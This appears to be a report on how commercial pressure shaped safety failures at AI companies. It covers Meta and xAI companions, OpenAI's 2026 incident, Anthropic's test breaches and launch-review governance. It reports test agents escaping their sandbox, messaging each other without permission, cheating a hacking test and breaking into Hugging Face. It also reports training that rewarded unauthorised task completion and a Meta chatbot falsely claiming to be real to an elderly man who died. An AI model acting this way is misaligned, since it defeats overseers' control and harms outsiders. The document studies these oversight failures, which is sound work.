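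Horwitz also reports the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old whose mind had never fully recovered from a stroke. A Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" flirted with him, insisted it was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and died. Meta's rules did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet. The company declined to comment on the death. It removed the passages about children from its rules but still allowed romantic role-play for adults.

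### What Meta changed, and what it has had to pay

Zuckerberg at first vetoed a proposal to keep companions away from younger teenagers. In late 2024, after a long campaign by staff who had enlisted senior executives, he agreed to bar teenagers' accounts from chatbots made by other users. The Journal cites employees and documents from the time, but Meta denies that Zuckerberg resisted safeguards. The ban did not cover Meta's own assistant, which still engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds when the Journal tested it in January 2025. Meta called the tests manipulative and unrepresentative, but then made a version for teenagers that refused to go beyond kissing. In January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial, it removed teenagers' access to AI companions until it could build a new version.

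In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting how safe Facebook and Instagram were for young users. In August, a judge added $567 million and ordered Meta to prevent children from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*). Meta said it would appeal. The order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline for the safeguards (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*).

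The $942 million total is less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion. CityNews' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook’s Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports that the company's shares fell by less than half a percent after the judge's ruling. Most of the case concerned Meta's social networks, so only an unknown part of the total relates to its chatbots. Meta's proposed $17 billion settlement with other states, also from August 2026, concerns children's data and the design of Facebook and Instagram. The California Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), does not mention chatbots.

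### Who could have refused?

The table compares the two cases, with the kind of evidence in brackets.

| | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | More time spent with Grok (unnamed staff) | More engaging chatbots (unnamed staff) |
| Feature | Sexual companions (internal instructions) and image editing for every X account (public record) | Romantic role-play, including with minors (internal rules) |
| Warning | X's safety teams (two unnamed people) | Heads of child safety, global safety and policy (court papers) |
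| Authority to refuse | Musk; no one else known | Zuckerberg (court papers); staff who approved the rules (internal rules) |
| Cost so far | Court order, lawsuits and open investigations (public record) | $942 million, under appeal, mostly over other harms (public record) |

Meta's safety staff knew whom to lobby, and with help from senior executives they eventually won a limit on teenagers' access. X's staff struggled to find the right team. Meta's formal process therefore gave objectors some influence and left a written record that a court could later examine.

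Meta's approval process may also have made the rules easier to follow without question, since a contractor training its chatbot could see that lawyers and an ethicist had approved them. xAI had less paperwork to provide that reassurance. The approvals at Meta mean little if the people who gave them had no power to block the rules, and it is unclear whether they did.

In both cases, the benefits of release arrived much sooner than the legal consequences. Grok's downloads rose within three weeks, while the main British and European investigations were still open nearly a year later. Meta released its companions in early 2024 and received its first court penalty two years later. A manager with a quarterly or yearly target could easily have collected the reward and changed jobs in the meantime.

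### An order or an incentive?

Staff might simply have been following orders, since both chief executives pushed for these products. If so, changing staff bonuses would have made little difference. Meta's refusal of parental controls fits this explanation best, because the people who wanted the controls were overruled, as they understood it, by Zuckerberg. When he later changed his mind about teenagers' access, the policy changed too.

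No public evidence shows that Zuckerberg asked for sensual chats with children. He reportedly complained that the chatbots were boring, and people below him worked out which limits to loosen. His complaints worked more like an incentive than an order, since staff who guess correctly what an impatient boss wants can expect approval, while those who add another safeguard risk a scolding. At xAI, the "user active seconds" metric would have worked similarly, because it defined success for teams without requiring them to make a jealous girlfriend character. None of the reporting links anyone's pay or promotion to these features, so the likely rewards were approval and status.

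Musk and Zuckerberg may also have acted out of conviction. Musk defended Grok's permissiveness as free speech, and Zuckerberg wanted to emphasise "choice and non-censorship", according to the summary of Meta's February 2024 meeting. A former employee said Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged" (Ha, 2026, *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?*). If he wanted that for its own sake, he might have pursued it even if it had brought in no users. There is also a reasonable case for letting adults have sexual conversations with a chatbot. That case doesn't justify including children or digitally undressing strangers, but limits on sexual content are harder to enforce than a complete ban.

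The chief executives also had incentives. Employees told the Journal that Zuckerberg said, "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this." Musk wanted Grok to catch up with ChatGPT. A chief executive's incentives can therefore become orders for everyone else. Better bonuses for engineers are not enough then. Either someone else needs the power to refuse a launch, or the chief executive needs to expect serious consequences for going ahead.

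Some evidence suggests that outside pressure can work. After Ofcom began investigating, xAI barred companions such as Ani from explicit conversations and stopped people in Britain from making or viewing pornography in the Grok app, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. xAI was evidently able to build these limits, but introduced them more than a year after releasing Ani.

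## Do the same pressures speed up hacking, autonomous and self-improving AI?

xAI and Meta set out to build the companions and image tools that got them into trouble. Dangerous capabilities usually arrive less deliberately, because they grow out of skills that customers and researchers want for harmless reasons.

### Useful skills that are also dangerous

Coding and hacking skills rose together in OpenAI's Astra, which makes sense because anyone who finds a program's mistakes can repair or exploit them. Customers also want AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to finish long jobs without asking for help. That persistence makes an agent harder to contain when it can finish only by breaking a rule. AI research combines coding, mathematics and running experiments, so progress in those skills brings a model closer to doing the work of the people who train it.

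A team that improves a model's coding can put the score in a launch announcement. If the model also gets better at hacking, that shows up in another team's safety tests and has no consequences for the first team unless it delays the launch. The incentives therefore favour improving both skills together, even if everyone involved would prefer the coding gains alone.

Developers sometimes make building models that act independently a goal in itself. In a description quoted by CyberScoop, OpenAI said it trained an internal research model to be more persistent and to work better with other agents. OpenAI never intended to release the model, but in July 2026 it drove most of an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems.

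The Chinese company Moonshot has provided a rough measure of how much hacking skill comes with general ability. To limit misuse, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one still gained 48 points instead of 57.5, or about five-sixths as much. Most of that gain presumably came from better coding and reasoning, though Moonshot may also have missed some of the attack material.

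The removal raised the model's failure rate on the test from 9.5% to 19%. It seems to have done Moonshot little harm. In early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the rankings of open-weight models, which anyone can download, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

Moonshot had a special reason to act during training because it can't recall a model that people have downloaded, whereas a company that runs a model on its own computers can add filters later or withdraw it. People who download the model could also train the missing skill back in. Still, a developer can give up at least a small part of a dangerous capability and stay competitive.

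### What OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, some of the agents left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages without permission, and 700 of them took part in the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). They were trying to cheat on the test, and nobody had told them to attack a company.

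OpenAI said in its first statement on the incident that it had turned off the filters that usually stop the models from pursuing dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure their maximum ability. That is a sensible way to run such a test, and it explains why OpenAI didn't block the agents, but the company could still have watched them closely.

Four people familiar with OpenAI's training told Reuters that the company often ran many tests at once and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, which summarises their accounts, adds that OpenAI did not monitor the test system by default.

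The table shows the main warnings and how OpenAI responded, mostly according to OpenAI's own technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No shutdown |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test could continue |
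| 5 July | An alert led staff to discover that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI closed the gaps it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | Another alert | OpenAI stopped the test and linked its models to the intrusion on 20 July |

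The intrusion itself took place between 11 and 13 July, so OpenAI had three chances to prevent it. The company admits that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) count 64 days between the first warning and the day OpenAI shut down the last copy of the model. They argue that words like "rogue" hide ordinary management failures, for which a company can be held responsible. OpenAI's report describes a rare combination of events, including previously unknown software flaws. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI could hardly have predicted the flaws, but it had evidence that its agents were getting past restrictions and chose to continue testing.

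Poor communication was part of the problem. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although one team had noticed it in May and on-call staff had identified it again in June. Barkett and colleagues had warned that safety knowledge at AI companies may never reach the people who make decisions.

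OpenAI may also have grown used to escapes. An anonymous employee told TIME that models had broken out of their test environments before and that staff always tried to patch the holes. If staff treat each escape as a flaw to fix, they don't have to ask whether the tests should continue. Vaughan described NASA coming to accept damaged seals in much the same way.

OpenAI already had better protection for its products than for its internal tests. The standard instructions and software around ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during such a test. The company's monitoring of models' written reasoning had focused on staff's use of coding agents, not on research. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Products were probably better protected because customers can complain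 and cancel their contracts if an agent misbehaves, and internal tests have no customers.

### Evidence of haste

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times story reprinted by DT Next, provides the most direct evidence that a deadline outweighed a warning. Months before the incident, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures.

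The Times saw the emails, so the warning is well supported. But the employees spoke anonymously, and the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. A launch date can't fully explain the incident, because the model that did most of the damage wasn't meant for release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI tested alongside it and later released, fits the explanation better. A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said OpenAI took safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

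OpenAI did not always welcome outsiders' reports of security flaws either. In July, researchers at Hacktron, a security company, told OpenAI they had found a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, the head of information security, replied that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. It paid another group $500 for finding a flaw that could expose a user's private chats on a compromised device. Payments this small give outsiders little reason to look for flaws, especially if the company might resent hearing about them.

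Haste can also affect how a company trains its models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that training sometimes rewarded agents for completing tasks by unauthorised means. This is an example of Kerr's folly, because engineers rewarded finished tasks while hoping for honest work. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

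The hacking test had a similar flaw. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the test's creators had suggested that some might be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also let some agents work on these tasks far longer than its products allow, to see the agents' full ability. Staff who run such a test are supposed to draw out everything a model can do, so even safety testing can reward people for pushing a model to its limits.

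Outside investigators have not established the organisational causes. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine records and talk to staff, but asked them to study only the period from 7 to 13 July, which came after the main warnings. Nguyen and colleagues note that their report did not assess how effective the safeguards were or how well OpenAI investigated. Outsiders therefore have to rely mostly on OpenAI's own report and on what unnamed employees have told reporters.

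### Anthropic's tests

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner that had left the test environment connected to the internet. The partner was a contractor called Irregular. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Meta attributed a similar incident to Irregular, which said it had fixed the problem and was developing new standards for safe testing.

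The September 2026 Hindustan Times feature *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that researchers at Anthropic at first took OpenAI's incident as proof that their own approach was safer. Anthropic disclosed another case of unauthorised access that month. It also said that its models would do harm when focused too narrowly on finishing a task.

A contractor's mistake is weaker evidence of commercial pressure than an executive citing a release date. But Anthropic, like OpenAI, did not notice at the time that its models were attacking real companies. Monitoring a test that everyone believes is sealed off is dull and produces no visible result when all goes well. The two-task model would predict that any developer that mainly rewards visible progress will neglect such work, even if its staff care about safety.

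### The race to automate AI research

AI companies increasingly use their models to help build the next ones. If the models did most of this work, each generation could speed up the development of the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. Many safety researchers fear it because people might not be able to check the results quickly enough to stay in control.

In June 2026, Anthropic filed confidentially to go public. Three days later, it said that it was on a path towards recursive self-improvement and that the world needed a way to slow or pause AI development. Less than a week after that, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that they were aiming to build an "automated AI researcher" and wanted a global body that could help slow development if necessary. OpenAI announced its own filing the same day. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to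 IPO* (Stan, 2026) points out that both companies also released new flagship models and offered free tools to attract developers around the same time.

An announcement of this kind can appeal to people worried about AI, as a warning, and to investors, as a sign that the company may soon have AI researchers that work around the clock. The dates alone don't show that either company timed its essay for investors, since a share sale takes months to prepare and talk of losing control could also frighten buyers. Emails about why each company chose its publication date would be better evidence.

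Automating research also makes rivals more reluctant to slow down. Suppose a new generation of models takes six months to build, and each one cuts the time needed for the next by 20%. The following generations take 4.8, 3.8 and 3.1 months. A three-month lead is half a generation at the start and almost a full generation by the end. A one-month pause would by then set a company back a third of a generation instead of a sixth. These numbers are invented, and real progress may slow when companies run short of chips or ideas. But if research does accelerate like this, companies will feel they have the most to lose from a pause when it might be most useful.

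Researchers care about this race for reasons other than money. In September, after hearing rumours that Anthropic had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famously difficult questions in mathematics, OpenAI set out to do the same. When an internal model succeeded, researchers phoned each other and celebrated on Slack. According to the Hindustan Times feature, people at the company saw it as a victory in the commercial race. Solving a mathematics problem harms nobody, but the reasoning ability it takes also helps with AI research.

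### How much goes to safety?

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. This amount was fixed, so its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company grew, although some accounts, such as the online guide Inkeybit, describe it as 20% of the total. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, the share would fall to 10% after one year and 2.5% after three. Kahn's sources, who told him that the team's requests were refused, suggest that it struggled to get even the promised amount.

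Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing resources for crucial research. Instapundit's *SKYNET SMILES* reposts a news report of the statement, in which Leike also called for OpenAI to put much more of its effort into security, monitoring and preparing for risks. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

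A department head who wants more resources is not a neutral witness. Lawfare considered whether OpenAI might have closed a division it no longer needed while the division's leaders tried to stay relevant. It found this implausible, partly because both leaders were outstanding AI engineers with skills well beyond safety. Leike had helped invent the human-feedback training method that made chatbots useful, and could presumably have succeeded in product research.

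There are few public figures for safety's share of staff or computing in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI estimates that its newest monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the work it covers. Monitoring would therefore make up roughly a sixth of the total if OpenAI monitored everything, which is a rough upper limit for that one activity, and about 9% if it monitored half. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI promised to use significantly more computing power for monitoring, but didn't say how much. The best available figure for staff comes from a report that xAI's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

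Other figures are indirect. General research roles fell from 23% of OpenAI's job advertisements in 2021 to 4.4% in 2024, according to OODA Loop's *The OpenAI Talent Exodus Gives Rivals an Opening* (2024). That suggests a shift from research to products, but safety jobs may have followed a different trend. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* describes a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing to stay ahead of rivals.

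A published percentage would help only if companies agreed on what to count as safety work. For instance, a company could count training on human feedback as either safety work or product development. The amount of computing power used on problems with no commercial benefit would be more revealing, though companies might argue about that too.

### What employees describe

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, interviewed people working at AI companies. Reuters reported in September 2026 that, according to these interviews, the companies celebrate people who build things more than people who urge caution. This fits how engineers described the Codex launch and the rise in ChatGPT's use, and such praise can influence staff even without a bonus scheme. But Palisade is known for warning about AI, so people who share its worries may have been more willing to take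 part.

Researchers can also gain status by publishing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that staff who tried to publish work on the risks of highly capable AI faced a "chilling effect", and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. If he was right, safety researchers had lost one of the few rewards that did not depend on a launch. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

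David Robinson, who worked on OpenAI's safety team, spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major models. In October 2026, he explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned. According to The Indian Express, he objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems appeared. He wanted precautions closer to those in nuclear power and aviation.

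*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Robinson's view that his colleagues "try to make good choices" but that the company fell short as it "sprints from one launch to the next". His experience makes him a valuable witness on launches, but a personal essay can't show how often haste changed a decision. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was tightening security and working more with outside testers.

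Axios spoke to more than 20 people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic for a report in November 2026. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) summarises the report, which found that ordinary researchers and executives disagreed over how fast to develop AI. Some staff accused management of putting winning the race ahead of safety. The researchers were also divided among themselves, with some believing people could keep control of much more capable systems and others wanting to pause the training of new models. Their concerns were mainly about unreleased models.

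Amodei said after Anthropic's stock market listing that rapid development and safety do not necessarily conflict. He promised that the company would not speed up training or release until it was confident enough in its models' safety, and that it would resist pressure from business and politicians.

Fear may also keep some employees from talking. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including two who had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they warned of a chilling effect on former colleagues, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. Interviews could therefore understate employees' concern. They could also overstate it, because worried people seek out reporters.

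### Rewards, rivalry or belief?

The explanation probably differs between the failure to contain test agents and the decision to build self-improving AI. Nobody at OpenAI argued that leaving agents unmonitored was good for the world, so haste, habit and poor communication explain that failure better than belief does. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic openly argue that advanced AI is worth building, which makes it much harder to separate their convictions from their incentives.

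Individual rewards may have influenced the on-call staff who let the test continue in June. Stopping it would have interrupted colleagues' work, while letting it run seemed harmless. No public evidence shows whether staff worried about interrupting colleagues. After the incident, OpenAI changed the rule so that staff who receive a serious alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Evidence is now required from people who want to continue, whereas before the Challenger disaster NASA required it from people who wanted to stop.

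OpenAI could compare how often staff stopped work after similar alerts before and after the new rule. If stops became much more common, reluctance to interrupt colleagues had probably mattered. The comparison would have to allow for better alerts and for the caution that follows any public disaster.

The evidence for rivalry between companies is clearer, and includes the executives' concern about release dates and the race to solve a mathematics problem. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, thinks competition gives companies little incentive to adopt safety controls on their own (NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*). His argument is convincing for an expensive precaution such as a long pause in training, but monitoring test agents costs much less than the intrusion did. The intrusion led to inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys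 general, so even a company that cared only about beating its rivals should have wanted to avoid it. Companies could measure the effect of rivalry by checking whether they shorten safety tests after a competitor's launch and lengthen them when they are comfortably ahead.

Executives also say that if American companies held back, China could overtake them. The American government takes this seriously, and President Trump called proposals for a slowdown a "hoax" that would weaken the country. The argument may affect how much companies invest and what they tell politicians, but little public evidence shows that it affects daily decisions about testing. In the reported cases, OpenAI's staff were comparing themselves with Anthropic or trying to meet a deadline. Competition with China is also no reason to neglect containment, because a well-guarded test doesn't help a Chinese competitor. Planning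 documents would show whether companies change their schedules in response to news of Chinese models.

Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. He seems sincere, but his statement isn't evidence of what Anthropic's other employees would do or whether their shares have made them more optimistic. Companies could ask staff for anonymous yearly forecasts of serious accidents and record when each person joined and sold shares. If people were already optimistic when they arrived, selection and belief would explain more of their optimism. The shares would be a more likely cause if people's estimates of risk fell as their holdings grew and rose again after they sold.

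## Can internal safety review stop a launch?

A safety review has stopped a major launch at least once. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the following month, because of how the model behaved in safety tests. But OpenAI's reviewers only give advice, and the chief executive, who also answers for the company's growth, makes the decision.

### Who reviews and who decides

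OpenAI's staff run automated tests on each frontier model before release and report the results. If the model has dangerous capabilities, they also describe the planned safeguards and the risk that would remain. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reads these reports. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose better ones. In unclear cases, it also decides whether a model needs this review.

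Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules on severe risks, the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses makes the final decision. The company's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but company leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and pick its chair. Leaders can also decide without the group, so it can't block a launch by delaying its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can examine decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a launch decision. Any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information, so it would be hard for leaders to ignore a warning without employees knowing.

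Since the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI has also required safety reviews at stages before launch. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it reaches customers. A review held only at launch would have missed the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release it. Early reviews also take place before the company has announced a launch date. OpenAI wrote only that it "may" discuss the results with the advisory group, so the group's role in these reviews is unclear.

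Anthropic has long given the launch decision to two people, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety framework. If both must agree, the officer can block a launch, which no safety official at OpenAI can do. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust rank above them. The trust's power is indirect because it elects directors and does not approve models.

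Google DeepMind's 2025 framework requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before the company launches a model that has reached a critical capability level. Internal councils review these arguments. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, leads one of them, the AGI Safety Council. Google has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust, so the highest authority is the board of its parent company, Alphabet.

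All three companies let their own executives decide whether to launch. A reasonable argument for this is that someone has to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, and a safety committee blamed for accidents but given no credit for useful products might block too much. A chief executive who makes the decision also can't blame a committee afterwards. But the arrangement protects the public only if the reviewers can reach an honest conclusion and the chief executive has a reason to respect it.

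### What makes a reviewer independent

Reviewers are more independent if the people they report to aren't responsible for meeting the launch date. OpenAI changed its arrangements in summer 2026, though accounts differ on how much. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate subjects. Constantin worried that no single team considered all the risks together any more. A shared boss outside the product teams would reduce that problem, provided the boss has time to combine the teams' findings.

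Reviewers' pay matters too, because they may own shares in the company. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, who became its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, holds a founder's stake. Kaplan may be scrupulous, but his role requires him to guard against a financial interest he shares.

Reviewers also need to see the model and its training records. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

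Apollo's terms show how much an outsider can learn and publish. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access to unreleased models and training data. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

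In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi praised the choice of organisations but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The assessors can embarrass OpenAI with a critical report, but OpenAI still decides whether to launch.

A reviewer also needs enough time, and the damage from a rushed review depends on whether the company releases models with unclear results. Suppose a company tests 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous. Thorough tests identify 8 of the dangerous models and clear 80 of the 90 safe ones, leaving 12 unclear. Rushed tests identify only 4 dangerous models and clear 50 safe ones, leaving 46 unclear. The company blocks the models identified as dangerous and releases the cleared ones. If it also releases the unclear models, rushing raises the number of dangerous models released from 2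 to 6. If it blocks them, no dangerous models are released, but rushing raises the number of safe models blocked from 10 to 40.

| Testing | Rule for unclear results | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | Release | 2 | 0 |
| Thorough | Hold back | 0 | 10 |
| Rushed | Release | 6 | 0 |
| Rushed | Hold back | 0 | 40 |

If the company releases models with unclear test results, rushing the tests triples the number of dangerous releases while saving the company time. If it holds those models back, rushing quadruples the number of safe products it delays, so the company has a commercial reason to pay for better tests. The numbers are invented, and real tests sometimes clear a dangerous model by mistake. But the rule for unclear results determines whether poor testing harms customers and the public or the company.

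OpenAI reports in its governance framework that it has treated models as reaching a danger threshold when it could not rule out that they had. It applies this rule only when judging what a model can do. If it treats a model as dangerous, it then judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and at that stage the chief executive can accept some remaining risk.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes going further. It argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. Engineers would then have to justify continuing even if nobody had objected. OpenAI presents full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

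### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often divide responsibility for risk among "three lines of defence". The people who run an activity are responsible for managing its risks day to day. A separate risk team sets limits and challenges their decisions. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board so that managers can't easily suppress their findings.

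At an AI company, engineers and product managers are responsible for the risk, and a safety team oversees them. Auditors could check whether reviewers had the time the company promised them, whether warnings reached the people in charge, and whether the chief executive's decisions followed the written rules. They wouldn't need to judge whether a model can hack a bank. At OpenAI, an auditor who traced a sample of earlier alerts might have found that reports about the agents' message board weren't reaching the leaders who needed them.

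More layers of review don't guarantee a better decision, since a risk department can fail, as Silicon Valley Bank's did. Engineers may also take less care if they expect a safety team to catch their mistakes, and the safety team may rely on the auditors in the same way. Auditors help most when they can talk to the board without the chief executive present and the board is willing to act.

Few AI companies have committed to anything like this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Anthropic scored 75% on that measure, and no other company scored above 25%.

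The researchers, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria covering how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and governs the people making decisions. They gave their reasoning, supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement with each score. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Suppose one company scores 80% on auditing and zero on setting risk limits, while another scores zero on auditing and 60% on risk limits. With equal weights, their averages are 40% and 30%, but a company that copied the better practice in each area would score 70%. For the real frameworks, the combined score was 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the best existing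 practices would earn 75% and the median company scored 20%.

Each practice is already in use at one or more companies, which weakens the excuse that better rules are impossible. Governance also needs fewer scientific breakthroughs than some other parts of safety. For example, a company can appoint an auditor without knowing how to measure a model's capacity for deception. It's less clear whether one company could adopt all the practices at a reasonable cost, or whether they would all suit it.

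Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a score of 18% doesn't show how much a company does in practice. A careless company with a detailed document could outscore a careful one with a vague document. Choosing the criteria and scores also took judgement. The study came out in December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its framework and OpenAI published the one it uses to meet legal requirements. The scores are therefore out of date as a ranking, but they give a baseline for judging later changes.

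Vague commitments can also be a rational response to the law. In California, a large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. It is harder to prove that a developer broke a promise to "consider" a pause than a promise to pause at a particular test score. The fine is small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but it still gives the lawyers who review the wording a reason to remove firm promises. Minimum requirements for a framework's contents would weaken that incentive.

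### Reviews that companies rushed or skipped

The best-known case of a rushed safety review came before the first release of GPT-4o in May 2024. In July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its main tests for catastrophic risk into about a week to meet the launch date. One employee told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." Staff had received invitations to a launch party before the tests showed whether the model was safe to release.

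OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It later rated GPT-4o medium risk, a level its rules at the time allowed it to release. The hurried tests may therefore have led to the right decision. But once the company had planned the party, a reviewer who needed two more weeks would have had to disrupt a public event and disappoint hundreds of colleagues.

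Sometimes a company tests a model in a product before the safety review takes place. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, had set up a joint safety board to approve major releases. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times about the test in 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had used an early version that the board had not reviewed beforehand.

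A 2025 Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey describes two further disputes over the same board. Altman reportedly told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the documents and found approval for only one. Altman also reportedly told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need the board's review. When Murati checked, the company's top lawyer denied saying so.

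These accounts come largely from people who were in conflict with Altman, and honest confusion over a new procedure could explain some of the events. The law firm that investigated Altman's dismissal concluded that worries about product safety had not caused it. Even so, the joint board could review only what someone sent it, and the people who decided what to send also wanted to launch. A release system that blocked any launch without a recorded approval would have settled the disputes without anyone having to trust Altman's account.

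Some testers who reviewed the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 disliked it, but OpenAI overruled them and released it. More review time wouldn't necessarily have helped. The testers needed either the power to block the release or a rule that gave their doubts more weight than an A/B test.

### What happened when OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt development of a model with Critical capabilities until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. OpenAI first had to apply this rule, its strictest, in August 2026, when it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements and continued the rest under tighter isolation and monitoring.

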